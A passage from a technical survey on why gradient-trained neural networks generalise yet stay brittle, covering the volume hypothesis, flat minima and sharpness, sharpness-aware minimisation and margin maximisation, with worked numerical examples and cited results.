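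The scale of the weights affects SGD but not guess and check. In a ReLU network of this kind, multiplying all the weights of one layer by 10 multiplies the output scores by 10, but the class with the highest score stays the same, and guess and check uses only that class. SGD follows a gradient that depends on the size of the scores. When the correct class leads by a score of $s$, the gradient of the logistic loss with respect to $s$ has magnitude $1/(1+e^{s})$, which is about 0.27 at a lead of 1 and about two billionths at a lead of 20. With large starting weights, the gradient was therefore almost zero soon after SGD had fitted the examples.

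Peleg and Hein also objected to the way Chiang and colleagues had matched networks before comparing them. Scaling up the weights of a network that fits its training data lowers its loss, so the raw loss is not a fair basis for matching. Chiang and colleagues therefore divided the scores by the product of the sizes of the weight matrices, where the size of a matrix is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. But this product tends to grow with width even when the network's behaviour stays the same. A $100 \times 100$ matrix that passes its input through unchanged has a size of 10, while a $400 \times 400$ matrix that does the same has a size of 20. Peleg and Hein divided instead by the steepest rate at which the score changed with the input at any training or test image.

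With properly scaled starting weights, SGD reached normalised losses so much lower than guess and check that hardly any networks could be matched. Peleg and Hein based their main conclusions on plain test accuracy, which needs no normalisation. In this setting, then, networks that generalise as well as SGD's are only a small fraction of those that fit. The typical fitting network still does far better than the 50% or so expected by chance. The architecture and the 16 examples account for about 33 points above chance, and SGD for another 13 or 14.

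### Width, depth and the size of the simplest explanation

Peleg and Hein then made the networks larger. Extra width improved the networks trained by SGD but had little effect on the randomly drawn ones, so they credited the benefit of width to SGD. Extra depth reduced the accuracy of both, which suggests that the architecture caused the decline.

In matrix factorisation, a product of weight matrices must reproduce a target matrix from partial information. *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (Alexander, Slutzky and colleagues, 2025) proves that guess and check generalises worse in this setting as the width increases, which makes it provably inferior to gradient descent in wide factorisations. The paper also proves that guess and check generalises better as the depth increases.

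A two-by-two matrix illustrates why width and depth could have opposite effects. Suppose the first row is $(2, 4)$, the second row starts with 3, and the last entry is unknown. If the true matrix is as simple as possible, with one row a multiple of the other, the missing entry is 6. Suppose we guess it by multiplying two random matrices with a layer of width $k$ between them, keeping only products that match the three known entries. Each entry of the product is a sum of $k$ random terms. As $k$ grows, the entries become independent, so the first three give no information about the fourth, and its values scatter around 0. In a product of many random matrices, however, one direction comes to dominate, so the rows become nearly proportional. A deep product that matches the three known entries will therefore usually have a last entry close to 6.

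The latest general theorem is more favourable to the volume hypothesis. Madhow and Wang (2026), in *Deep lifts*, study a ReLU network of width $W$ and depth $D$ whose weights are a uniformly random choice from all those, within fixed limits, that fit the data. They assume that a smaller network of width $w$ and depth $d$ can already explain the data. Up to constants and logarithmic factors, the chance of a wrong prediction on a new input is then, with high probability, at most

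$$\frac{w\,d\,W\,D}{n}$$

The proof relies on the redundancy of large networks. A large network can reproduce the small one in a vast number of ways, because many of its weights can vary without changing the output much. These near-copies make up so much of the space of weights that fit the training data that a network drawn at random from it is likely to behave like the small one. Earlier proofs for deep networks needed to restrict the weights to a discrete set of values.

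Suppose a network of width $w = 10$ and depth $d = 3$ explains the data, and the large network has width $W = 1{,}000$ and depth $D = 10$. The product $wdWD$ is 300,000, while the large network has about 9 million weights. Ignoring constants, the guarantee becomes informative at a few hundred thousand examples, far fewer than the number of weights. But the bound also grows with $W$, so for a fixed number of examples it gives no guarantee for a wide enough network. The bound is therefore consistent with the failure that Alexander and colleagues proved.

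Madhow and Wang also allow some training labels to be wrong. If a fixed share $\varepsilon$ of them is wrong, the bound becomes roughly $W\varepsilon$. At a width of 1,000, the bound is therefore uninformative unless fewer than one label in a thousand is wrong, a condition many real datasets would not meet.

### Counting the solutions that fit

The theorem suggests that random sampling should catch up as the training set grows, but guess and check becomes too slow to test this. Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, used a method from statistical physics to estimate how many weight settings have a given accuracy without needing to find them by chance.

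In the experiments, every weight was either −1 or 1, so a network with $N$ weights had $2^N$ possible settings. The density of states, $g(A, Q)$, is the number of settings with training accuracy $A$ and test accuracy $Q$. Suppose a network has three weights, and so eight settings, four of which fit the training data. If one of these four scores 60% on the test and the other three score 80%, then $g(100\%, 60\%) = 1$ and $g(100\%, 80\%) = 3$, and a setting chosen at random from the four scores 80% three times out of four. The smallest network in the experiments had 75,958 weights.

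The Wang-Landau algorithm estimates $g$ by a random walk through the weight settings. It begins with the same estimate for every pair of accuracies and then repeats these steps:

1. Flip a few randomly chosen weights (between three and nine in these experiments) and measure the new accuracies $A'$ and $Q'$.
2. Accept the change with probability $\min(1,\ g(A,Q)/g(A',Q'))$, using the current estimates. Otherwise go back to the previous weights.
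3. Multiply the estimate for the pair where the walk now stands by a factor $f$, which starts at about 2.718, and add one to a count of visits to that pair.
4. When the walk has visited all pairs about equally often, reset the counts and replace $f$ by its square root.

The second step steers the walk away from common pairs. If one pair's estimate is a thousand times another's, the walk always accepts a move from the common pair to the rare one, but accepts the reverse move only once in a thousand attempts. If an estimate is too low, the walk visits that pair too often, and each visit raises the estimate. The visits even out only when the estimates are proportional to the true counts. As $f$ approaches 1, the corrections become smaller. Pakman and colleagues ran several walks over overlapping ranges of accuracy and let them exchange settings. The longest run took 645 hours.

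They measured random sampling by the test accuracy at which $g$ peaks among settings with perfect training accuracy. For the base network on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, random sampling reached 28.5% with 30 training examples and full-batch training reached 58.7%. With 600 examples, the figures were 75.0% and 88.5%. The table gives the lead of gradient-based training over random sampling, in percentage points, for all three networks on MNIST and on Fashion-MNIST, a similar collection of clothing images.

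| Data and network | Full batch, 30 examples | Full batch, 300 | Full batch, 600 | Small batches, 30 examples | Small batches, 300 | Small batches, 600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, base | 30.2 | 16.6 | 13.5 | 27.4 | 11.7 | 6.7 |
| MNIST, deeper | 25.7 | 8.3 | 12.6 | 16.7 | 6.5 | 7.1 |
| MNIST, wider | 28.6 | 15.4 | 11.9 | 27.1 | 14.9 | 10.2 |
| Fashion-MNIST, base | 27.1 | 14.4 | 9.1 | 24.6 | 7.3 | 8.4 |
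| Fashion-MNIST, deeper | 21.2 | 11.3 | 5.4 | 17.5 | 6.1 | 6.8 |
| Fashion-MNIST, wider | 27.8 | 15.5 | 11.5 | 25.6 | 14.9 | 11.7 |

The lead of gradient-based training shrank in all twelve comparisons between 30 and 300 examples. Between 300 and 600, it grew in four of them, though by no more than the reported variation in training results. Gradient-based training was still ahead in all twelve at 600 examples.

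Whether the advantage of full-batch training diminishes also depends on how we measure it. A lead in percentage points has to shrink as both methods approach 100% accuracy. For the base network on MNIST, random sampling made 1.7 times as many errors as full-batch training with 30 examples and 2.2 times as many with 600. By this ratio, the advantage of full-batch training grew for all three networks on MNIST and shrank for all three on Fashion-MNIST.

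Pakman and colleagues wanted to reconcile Peleg and Hein's result with *High-entropy advantage in neural networks' generalizability*, a 2026 paper by E. Yang, X. Zhang and colleagues. That group had used larger training sets and found that, in many models, the typical low-loss setting generalised at least as well as a carefully tuned SGD solution. Training-set size could plausibly explain the disagreement. But the trend would have to continue well beyond 600 examples for random sampling to match SGD, and nobody has yet tested that with this method.

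In the same experiments, small batches, which make updates noisier, gave lower accuracy than full batches in 16 of the 18 comparisons and higher accuracy in the other two, by 1.4 and 0.2 points. These results may not apply to plain SGD and plain gradient descent, because both the small-batch and full-batch runs used Adam to compute the updates. They also may not apply to ordinary networks, which have continuous weights, because the experiments restricted each weight to two values.

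### SGD as an approximate Bayesian sampler

If randomly chosen networks that fit the training data generalise well, SGD might just be a fast way of drawing one. An earlier version of this idea relied on batch noise. *Stochastic Gradient Descent as Approximate Bayesian Inference* (2017) analyses SGD with a constant learning rate, which first approaches a minimum and then keeps bouncing around it. With suitable settings, the weights it visits approximate samples from a Bayesian posterior, a distribution that makes weights more probable the better they fit the data and the more plausible they were beforehand. *A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2017) adds that such a sampler would favour minima with more probability around them. The match would be exact only if the noise were equally strong in all directions and the same everywhere. Geiping and colleagues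 point out in their literature review that the noise in real networks is much stronger in some directions than in others.

Mingard and colleagues tested the idea without relying on the noise. For a function $f$ that fits the training set $S$, the Bayesian probability is

$$P_B(f \mid S) = \frac{P(f)}{P(S)}$$

where $P(f)$ is the chance that random weights compute $f$, and $P(S)$ is the chance that they fit the training set. If random weights compute $f$ once in a million draws and fit the training set once in ten thousand, then one fitting draw in a hundred computes $f$. This is the distribution that guess and check samples from. Mingard and colleagues compared it with the probability that SGD, started from random weights, arrives at $f$.

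Their main experiment used a fully connected network and 10,000 MNIST images, and the task was to tell even digits from odd ones. They treated two networks as computing the same function if they gave the same labels to 100 test images, which leaves $2^{100}$, or about $10^{30}$, possible functions. In a million samples from each distribution, the same few tens of functions made up 90% of the probability. For these functions, the two probabilities usually differed by less than a factor of ten. SGD mislabelled 1.88% of the test images on average and the Bayesian sampler 1.61%, so random sampling did slightly better on this task.

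This result is weaker support for the volume hypothesis than it seems, because Mingard and colleagues drew the Bayesian samples from a Gaussian process rather than from real networks. A Gaussian process is a statistical model that matches a randomly drawn network exactly only when the network's layers are infinitely wide, and Peleg and Hein object that practical networks are not in that regime. The matrix example also shows that random sampling can fail badly at infinite width. Unlike matrix entries, however, two similar images overlap in most of their pixels, so even an infinitely wide random network tends to give them related outputs.

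In their main experiment, Mingard and colleagues stopped SGD at the end of the first pass in which it had fitted every training example, before any bias that develops later could have much effect. But the agreement persisted when they trained with Adagrad, a variant of SGD, until it had completed 64 passes with no training errors. The amount of data may better explain why their result differs so much from Peleg and Hein's, since 10,000 examples rule out far more bad solutions than 16 do.

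### What this means for brittleness

Even if random sampling and SGD were equally accurate on ordinary test images, they might not be equally robust. Mingard and colleagues define a function as the list of labels a network gives to 100 unaltered images. Two networks with identical lists can differ greatly in how close their decision boundaries pass to those images, as the vertical and slanted lines did when they separated the same two classes in the plane.

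None of the results above compares the robust accuracy of randomly drawn and gradient-trained networks. The closest evidence is Peleg and Hein's estimate of the input margin, the distance from an image to the nearest point where the network's decision changes. They divided each network's lead in score by the steepest rate of change they measured, and these estimated margins were larger for SGD than for guess and check. This suggests SGD makes networks less brittle than a random choice would. But Peleg and Hein measured the rate of change only at real images, and the score may change faster at the points between them, where an attacker would look.

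Liu and colleagues also found poor generalisation and brittleness together in their experiment. They attacked their networks by changing every pixel once, in the direction that most increases the loss. The networks that had started from random labels and generalised badly also lost more accuracy under this attack.

These findings are compatible with Vardi and colleagues' theorem that gradient flow can converge to non-robust networks even when robust ones exist. The theorem compares the trained network with an unusually robust one. A network found by gradient descent could be much less robust than that one and still be more robust than most networks that fit the data.

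Whether gradient descent causes brittleness could be tested directly at a small scale. Peleg and Hein's setting supplies thousands of networks, some trained by gradient descent and others drawn at random, that fit the same 16 images, and one could search for the smallest perturbation that fools each. If the randomly drawn networks were at least as brittle as the trained ones, the gradient dynamics could not be the main cause of brittleness there, and the architecture, the data and the objective would be better candidates. If the randomly drawn networks were more robust, gradient descent would be trading robustness for accuracy.

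## Flat minima and sensitivity to inputs

Many researchers have suspected that networks trained with SGD generalise well because SGD settles in flat minima, where small changes to the weights barely raise the training loss. The evidence for this is mixed. Flatness in the weights also gives only limited protection against small changes to the inputs, though one might expect a network that tolerates changes to its weights to tolerate these too.

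### How the step size limits sharpness

The usual measure of sharpness is the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss with respect to the weights. This eigenvalue is the curvature in the direction where the loss curves upwards most.

Take a single weight $w$ with loss $\lambda w^2/2$. The sharpness is $\lambda$ and the gradient is $\lambda w$, so one step of gradient descent gives

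$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \eta\lambda w_t = (1 - \eta\lambda)\,w_t$$

The weight approaches the minimum at zero only if $|1 - \eta\lambda| < 1$, which for positive $\lambda$ means $\lambda < 2/\eta$. With a step size $\eta$ of 0.1, $\lambda$ must be below 20. At $\lambda = 15$, each step multiplies the weight by −0.5, so the weight overshoots zero but still converges. At $\lambda = 25$, each step multiplies it by −1.5, so a weight that starts at 1 moves to −1.5, then 2.25, then about −3.4.

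Near a minimum, a real network's loss is roughly quadratic, and each eigenvector of the Hessian behaves like this single weight. Gradient descent therefore can't settle in a minimum with sharpness above $2/\eta$, and larger steps rule out more sharp minima.

Batch noise can lower the limit further. Suppose $w = 0$ fits two training examples, one with curvature $2\lambda$ and one with none, so the average is still $\lambda$. With one example per batch, a step multiplies the weight by either $1 - 2\eta\lambda$ or 1. The average of the squared multiplier is $1 - 2\eta\lambda + 2\eta^2\lambda^2$, which is below 1 only if $\lambda < 1/\eta$, so the limit falls from 20 to 10. If one example in a hundred supplied all the curvature, the limit would be 0.2, but if all the examples had equal curvature, it would stay at 20. Small batches therefore exclude minima where a few examples supply most of the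 curvature. Ma and Ying (2021), in *On Linear Stability of SGD and Input-Smoothness of Neural Networks*, give the general condition.

### The edge of stability

These limits restrict where training can end, but sharpness also follows a regular pattern during training. In *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*, Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021) tracked sharpness during full-batch gradient descent on several architectures. It rose until it reached $2/\eta$, then hovered at or just above that value. On CIFAR-10, only impractically small steps avoided this. With SGD, sharpness did not level off at any fixed value, but large steps and small batches kept it lower.

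On a quadratic loss, sharpness above $2/\eta$ makes the weights diverge. In real networks, the loss oscillates but still falls in the long run. *A Journey to the Edge of Stability* (2026) lists several proposed explanations, including self-stabilisation, in which the oscillations themselves reduce the sharpness. The loss $yx^2/2$, with weights $x$ and $y$, shows how this can work. The curvature in the $x$ direction is $y$, and each step lowers $y$ by $\eta x^2/2$. With a step size $\eta$ of 0.1 and $y$ slightly above 20, $x$ oscillates more and more widely. By the time $x$ reaches 3, each step lowers $y$ by 0.45, so $y$ soon falls below 20 and the oscillations die down. In a real network, training tends to push the sharpness up again, so it stays near the limit.

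*Understanding Edge-of-Stability Training Dynamics with a Minimalist Example* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2022) constructs another simple function with this behaviour and rigorously explains why its final sharpness is just below $2/\eta$. *The Origin of Edge of Stability* (2026) derives the threshold from a function of two consecutive weight settings. Momentum and batch size can shift the threshold.

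A trained network's sharpness therefore depends partly on the step size its developers chose. If flatter networks turn out to be more accurate, the cause may be some other effect of the step size.

### Why flatness might help generalisation

The test loss is a slightly different function of the weights from the training loss, so its minimum is in a slightly different place. Suppose the test loss has the same shape but is shifted by 0.1. At the weights that minimise the training loss, the test loss is then $\lambda \times 0.1^2/2$ above its minimum, where $\lambda$ is the sharpness. This difference is 0.1 when the sharpness is 20, but 0.01 when it is 2.

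Hochreiter and Schmidhuber proposed in the 1990s that flat minima generalise better. The idea became prominent after Keskar and colleagues (2017) reported that small-batch training reached flatter minima with lower test error than large-batch training. Full-batch training can match SGD with suitable adjustments, so good generalisation doesn't require small batches, though it might still require flatness.

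Batch noise may also help by making solutions depend less on which examples happened to be in the training set. Lan, Schäfer and Liu (2025) argue this in *A Bootstrap Perspective on Stochastic Gradient Descent*. SGD implicitly penalises the variation in gradients between batches, and they treat this variation as an estimate of how much the solution would change if the training data had been collected again.

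### The rescaling objection

Dinh and colleagues (2017) objected that sharpness can change while the network's function stays the same. In a ReLU network, multiplying one layer by a positive number and dividing the next by the same number leaves every output unchanged.

Suppose a network $f(x) = v\max(0, ux)$ with positive weights is trained on the input 1 with target 1 and loss $(f(x)-1)^2/2$. All weights with $uv = 1$ fit perfectly and compute the same function. Their sharpness is $u^2 + v^2$, which is 2 for $u = v = 1$ but 100.01 for $u = 10$ and $v = 0.1$. Both networks have the same test and robust accuracy, so a network doesn't need low sharpness to generalise well.

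The objection is weaker for networks that SGD finds. Ma and Ying point out that gradient flow keeps the layers of a ReLU network balanced. In the example, it keeps $u^2 - v^2$ constant, so weights that start similar in size do not end up at 10 and 0.1. In a network they trained on Fashion-MNIST, the norm of the first layer grew only from 1.03 to 2.27 over 50,000 steps.

Another response is to use adaptive sharpness, a measure that rescaling does not affect. It allows each weight to change in proportion to its size, so a weight of 10 can move 100 times as far as a weight of 0.1. By this measure, both networks in the example have a sharpness of 2.

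### How well sharpness predicts accuracy

Even this corrected measure, adaptive sharpness, is a poor guide to accuracy in modern networks. *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2023) compared 56 vision transformers trained on ImageNet, with test errors between 21.8% and 37.2%. Adaptive sharpness did not identify the better models. When it was measured without normalising the networks' output scores, the flattest models tended to have the highest error, on both ordinary and shifted images.

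They also studied 72 versions of CLIP, a network pretrained on images and captions, most of them fine-tuned on ImageNet with different settings. Flatter versions did consistently worse on sketches and other unusual images. Larger learning rates probably explain this, since they led to flatter solutions but also changed more of the features CLIP had learned from its much larger original dataset. In 50 copies of the language model BERT that differed only in their random seed, error on one shifted test ranged from 45% to 95% but had a negligible correlation with sharpness.

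Sharpness does predict accuracy in some narrower comparisons. Andriushchenko and colleagues found a strong correlation among ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10 with the same data augmentation. Across all the ResNets, the rank correlation between sharpness and test error was 0.30 or −0.36, depending on whether they normalised the scores. Earlier studies that mainly varied the learning rate and batch size may have found a link that does not extend to other changes in training.

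There may be no single measure of sharpness that works for all data. Andriushchenko and colleagues illustrate this with a linear predictor whose coefficients are products of two weights. For a suitable rescaling, average-case adaptive sharpness is the sum of the coefficients' absolute values, and worst-case adaptive sharpness is the largest absolute value. The coefficients $(1, 0, 0, 0)$ score 1 on both measures, while $(0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5)$ scores 2 on the first and 0.5 on the second. The average-case measure is better suited to data where only a few inputs matter, and the worst-case measure to data where many matter about equally.

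Flatness on the training data may not carry over to the test data. In *Incorruptible Neural Networks* (2026), one network trained on CIFAR-100 with random changes to its weights had a flatter training loss than any of the networks trained to avoid sharp minima directly, but two of those networks had a flatter test loss than it did.

### From weights to inputs

Sharpness concerns changes to the weights, whereas an adversarial example changes the input. The two are connected because the first layer multiplies the input by a weight matrix. Write the network's output as $f = g(W_1x)$, and let $s$ be the gradient of $f$ with respect to the product $W_1x$. The chain rule gives

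$$\nabla_{W_1}f = s\,x^\top, \qquad \nabla_x f = W_1^\top s$$

The first gradient has size $\|s\|\,\|x\|$. The second has size at most $\|W_1\|\,\|s\|$, where $\|W_1\|$ is the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch a vector. Eliminating $\|s\|$ gives the inequality that Ma and Ying use:

$$\|\nabla_x f\| \le \frac{\|W_1\|}{\|x\|}\,\|\nabla_{W_1}f\|$$

If the first layer has norm 2, the input has length 10, and the first-layer weight gradient has size 5, then the input gradient has size at most 1. A very small change to the input then changes the output by at most about the length of that change.

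When a network trained with squared loss fits its training data perfectly, the sum of the Hessian's eigenvalues equals the average squared gradient of the network's output with respect to its weights, taken over the training examples. If this sum is small, the output's gradients with respect to the inputs must also be small on average, unless the first layer's weights are large or some inputs are very small. In Ma and Ying's experiments on Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, the two kinds of gradient were strongly correlated, and training with large steps and small batches reduced both.

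The step-size limit alone gives a much weaker guarantee. With a step size of 0.1, each eigenvalue can be as large as 20, so the eigenvalues of a network with a million weights could add up to 20 million.

The inequality also bounds only the gradient at a given input, and the function may change quickly a short distance away. Suppose a network that takes a single number as input includes the term $100\max(0, x - 1.01)$. At a training input of $x = 1$, this term and its derivatives with respect to the input and its own weights are all zero, so it adds nothing to the sharpness or the input gradient there. At $x = 1.05$, however, it adds 4 to the output.

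To extend the guarantee to nearby inputs, Ma and Ying assume that the weight gradient does not grow much when the weights move slightly. The assumption helps because a small change to $x$ changes $W_1x$ in the same way as a suitable change to $W_1$. But flatness at the training points does not ensure this assumption, and the guarantee covers only inputs close to those points.

### When flatness protects against an attacker

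For classifiers, flatness can also reflect confidence. Walter, Adilova and colleagues (2025), in *When Flatness Does (Not) Guarantee Adversarial Robustness*, studied a measure called relative sharpness in the last layer. For one example and the standard classification loss, it is

$$\kappa = \|W\|^2\,\|\phi\|^2\sum_j p_j(1 - p_j)$$

where $W$ contains the last layer's weights, $\phi$ is the list of features that enters it, and $p_j$ is the predicted probability of class $j$. With two classes, the sum is 0.5 when the network is undecided and about 0.02 when it is 99% sure. The correct label does not appear in the formula, so a confident mistake is as flat as a confident correct answer.

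Walter and colleagues tracked sharpness step by step during an attack on CIFAR-10 images. Sharpness rose as an image approached the decision boundary, peaked there, and fell almost to zero once the network confidently misclassified it.

They also flattened trained networks by multiplying the last layer's weights by up to 50. During an attack, the loss then stayed nearly constant for longer before rising suddenly. But this rescaling does not change which class scores highest, so the input margin stays the same and the flatter network is no harder to fool.

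The same paper gives a radius within which an attacker supposedly cannot raise the loss by more than a chosen amount. *When a Flatness Proxy Is Not a Function* (Opazo, 2026) shows that this guarantee can fail. The proof omits the gradient for a single example, which usually isn't zero even at a minimum of the training loss, where the gradients average to zero over all the training examples.

Opazo's counterexample has three copies of the input 1, two labelled as class 1 and one as class 0. The best the network can do is give class 1 a probability of two-thirds. Changing the input to 0.99 raises the loss on a class-1 example by 0.00232, more than 210 times what the published bound allows. The term missing from the bound also matters in trained networks. When Opazo changed the last layer's features by 0.1% of their length in five CIFAR-10 ResNets, the missing term was typically about 10.6 times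 as large as the bound's curvature term.

The corrected bound on the increase in loss is

$$\|d\|\,\|g\| + \frac{D^2}{8}\|d\|^2$$

where $d$ is the change in the features, $g$ is the gradient of the example's loss with respect to them, and $D$ is the greatest distance between the weight vectors of any two classes. In the counterexample, the bound is almost exactly equal to the true increase. It applies to changes in the features, however, so a guarantee for images also needs a limit on how fast the features change with the pixels.

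Flatness correlates more closely with robustness when researchers measure it on the loss under attack. *Relating Adversarially Robust Generalization to Flat Minima* (2021) reports a correlation of 0.85 between this kind of flatness and robustness, across many models and training methods. This measure already includes the attack, so the result doesn't show that flatness of the ordinary training loss makes networks robust.

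### Sharpness-aware minimisation

If flatness itself helps, training for it directly should improve accuracy. Foret and colleagues introduced sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) in 2020 for this purpose. It aims to minimise the highest loss within a distance $\rho$ of the current weights, and approximates this in four steps:

1. Compute the gradient $g$ of the batch loss at the current weights $\theta$.
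2. Move uphill to $\theta + \rho g/\|g\|$.
3. Compute the gradient at this new point.
4. Return to $\theta$ and take an ordinary step using the gradient from the new point.

Each SAM update needs two gradient computations, which roughly doubles the computation needed for training. The second gradient makes the update larger, mainly in sharp directions. For the loss $(10w_1^2 + w_2^2)/2$ at the point $(1, 1)$, the ordinary gradient is $(10, 1)$. With a perturbation radius of $\rho = 0.1$, SAM uses approximately $(11, 1.01)$, an increase of 10% in the sharp direction and 1% in the flat one.

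SAM can improve both clean and robust accuracy. The table shows results from *On the Duality Between Sharpness-Aware Minimization and Adversarial Training* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2024) for image perturbations with a Euclidean length of at most 0.125.

| Training method | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Adam | 76.0% | 3.4% |
| SAM | 78.7% | 25.4% |
| Adversarial training with a limit on each pixel value | 58.3% | 52.4% |
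| Adversarial training with a limit on total length | 64.2% | 57.5% |

The 22-point gain in robust accuracy is large, but the attack was weak compared with the usual one, which may change every number in a CIFAR-10 image by 0.031, for a total change with an L2 length of about 1.7. The baseline was trained with Adam, so the comparison does not show how much SAM improves on SGD. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization Alone can Improve Adversarial Robustness* (Wei, Zhu and Zhang, 2023), an earlier paper by members of the same team, also found higher robustness without a loss of clean accuracy.

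Zhang, He and colleagues explain the gain using a version of the distribution from Tsipras and colleagues described earlier. It has one feature that is hard to reverse and many weak features that are easy to reverse. In this setting, SAM shifts weight towards the hard-to-reverse feature, but less than adversarial training does. If the weak features have an average strength of 0.2 and both methods use a radius of 0.1, adversarial training doubles the relative weight of the hard-to-reverse feature, while SAM raises it by less than 1%.

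SAM may also help under distribution shift. *Towards Understanding The Calibration Benefits of Sharpness-Aware Minimization* (2025) reports that SAM generalised much better than SGD on shifted data. On ordinary test images, SGD was almost as accurate as SAM when the researchers combined several networks. Higher test accuracy may therefore not fully explain the gain under shift, though measuring effective robustness would test this better.

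These benefits may not come from flatness. In *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima*, Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams (2025) found that SAM, weight decay and data augmentation often led to sharper minima, sometimes with better accuracy and robustness. They also found that a tighter decision boundary can increase sharpness even when a network generalises perfectly.

### Stability and simple solutions

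SAM and SGD may also favour solutions that use the same features for many examples. *A Unified Stability Analysis of SAM vs SGD* (Chang and Khanna, 2025) extends the stability limit to both methods. On a quadratic loss, SAM behaves as if a curvature of $\lambda$ were $\lambda + c\lambda^2$, where $c$ is $\rho$ divided by the size of the gradient and is treated as constant. With a step size of 0.1 and $c = 0.05$, the full-batch stability limit on $\lambda$ falls from 20 to about 12.4.

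With small batches, stability also depends on coherence, a measure of how much the examples' losses curve in the same directions. Coherence is $n$ when $n$ examples all have the same curvature in a single shared direction, and 1 when each curves in a separate direction, as when a two-layer ReLU network memorises each example with a different unit. For a given sharpness, lower coherence makes a solution less stable, for the same reason that the earlier limit fell to 0.2 when one example in a hundred supplied all the curvature.

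Chang and Khanna apply this to inputs made of $+1$s and $-1$s, where the label is the product of the first two numbers. They construct networks that fit the data using the first $C$ numbers, with one unit for each of the $2^C$ possible patterns. With $C = 2$, each unit handles about a quarter of the examples. With $C = 10$ and 1,000 examples, each handles about one, which is close to memorisation. All these solutions have the same sum of Hessian eigenvalues, but coherence is higher for small $C$. They conclude that SGD favours the simpler solutions and SAM favours them even more.

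The argument is weaker than it looks because their condition for SGD to diverge depends on the ratio of coherence to the largest eigenvalue, and both fall by about the same factor as $C$ grows. The condition alone therefore does not favour simple solutions. Networks that started near a simple solution did converge faster in their experiments, but higher curvature could also explain that.

Their full training runs give only modest support. Compared with SGD, the strongest version of SAM lowered the largest Hessian eigenvalue from 6.8 to 3.8. It also lowered the coherence from 134 to 66, although under the theory SAM should favour coherent solutions. The number of components needed to describe 90% of the variation in the learned features, a rough measure of complexity, fell only from 6.2 to 5.6.

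## Margin maximisation and why it can leave small input margins

Gradient descent tends to separate the training examples by a wide margin, which makes linear classifiers robust. But in a network with hidden units, training widens the margin relative to the size of the weights, which can leave the inputs close to the decision boundary. For one family of datasets, researchers have proved that the resulting networks are accurate on new examples but much easier to fool than other networks that are just as accurate. This is the strongest theoretical evidence that a single bias can produce both generalisation and brittleness.

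### Why linear classifiers reach the widest margin

A linear classifier gives an input $x$ the score $w \cdot x$ and chooses the class from the sign of that score. If the labels $y$ are $+1$ and $-1$, a correctly classified input is $y\,(w \cdot x)/\|w\|$ from the boundary. Doubling $w$ doubles every score but does not move the boundary, so we can fix the scale by requiring $y_i\,(w \cdot x_i) \ge 1$ for every training example. The nearest example is then at least $1/\|w\|$ from the boundary, and the shortest $w$ that meets the requirement gives the widest margin.

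Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2018) proved in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* that gradient descent on the logistic loss converges to this direction whenever a linear boundary can separate the classes. The loss contains no term for the margin, so the effect comes from how the loss shrinks as scores grow. An example with a large signed score $s = y\,(w \cdot x)$ contributes to the gradient with a weight of roughly $e^{-s}$. An example with a score of 2 therefore contributes about $e^2 \approx 7.4$ times as much as one with the same norm and a score of 4. Once the weights have grown fivefold, the scores are 10 and 20, and the ratio is $e^{10} \approx 22{,}000$. From then on, nearly every update moves the boundary away from the nearest examples, until it can't move away from one without approaching another.

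*Convergence of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* proves the widest-margin result for a large family of losses that fall faster than any power of the score, and shows that it fails for losses with heavier tails. If the loss falls as $1/s$, the pull falls as $1/s^2$, so the example with a score of 2 pulls four times as hard as the one with a score of 4. This ratio stays the same however large the weights become.

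The margin here is measured in Euclidean distance. Even for a linear function, the kind of margin that training widens can depend on the architecture. Vardi's survey covers diagonal linear networks, in which each layer rescales each input number separately. With two such layers, training favours a small sum of absolute coefficients instead of a short coefficient vector. For a single positive example at $(2, 1)$, the shortest coefficient vector that gives a score of 1 is $(0.4, 0.2)$, and the one with the smallest absolute sum is $(0.5, 0)$. The first vector's boundary is farther from the example in Euclidean distance, at 2.24 against 2. The second is safer if an attacker may change each number by up to the same amount, because that amount must be at least 2 to reach the second boundary and only 1.67 to reach the first.

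### The corresponding theorem for networks

The result for networks needs a property called homogeneity, which means that multiplying all the weights by a positive number $\alpha$ multiplies the score by a fixed power of $\alpha$. The two-layer ReLU network

$$f_\theta(x) = \sum_j v_j \max(0,\ w_j \cdot x + b_j)$$

has this property, because doubling every $v_j$, $w_j$ and $b_j$ multiplies the score by four. Deeper ReLU networks have it too if they have no skip connections and no bias terms after the first layer.

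Lyu and Li (2019) and Ji and Telgarsky (2020) studied gradient flow on such networks with the logistic or exponential loss. Suppose that the average loss over $n$ examples falls below $1/n$ at some point, which can happen only if the network classifies every example correctly. They proved that the loss then tends to zero, the weights grow without limit, and the direction of the weights converges to a KKT point of the parameter-space margin problem:

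$$\min_\theta\ \tfrac{1}{2}\|\theta\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad y_i f_\theta(x_i) \ge 1 \ \text{ for every } i$$

KKT stands for Karush, Kuhn and Tucker. In a problem without constraints, one looks for minima among the points where the gradient is zero, and the KKT conditions play the same role when there are constraints. For this problem, the main condition is

$$\theta = \sum_i \lambda_i\, y_i\, \nabla_\theta f_\theta(x_i), \qquad \lambda_i \ge 0$$

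where $\lambda_i$ is zero unless example $i$ has a score of exactly 1 for its own class. In other words, the weights are a combination of the gradients from the examples that only just meet the constraint. Every solution of the problem satisfies the KKT conditions, but Vardi points out that a KKT point need not be even a local minimum. The theorem therefore shows a tendency towards small weights without guaranteeing the smallest.

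There is some evidence that the conditions describe networks trained in practice. If the weights are a combination of gradients from particular examples, those examples should be recoverable from the weights. According to *ImpMIA* (2025), researchers have recovered dozens of training images this way, almost pixel for pixel. So far this has worked only for simple models trained on at most a few thousand examples.

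### Why small weights can go with small input margins

In a linear classifier, the weight vector $w$ is also the gradient of the score with respect to the input, so keeping $w$ short limits how fast the score can change. In a network, many kinds of input can share one hidden unit. Sharing reduces the total size of the weights, but also makes the score for each kind of input sensitive to directions that matter only for the other kinds.

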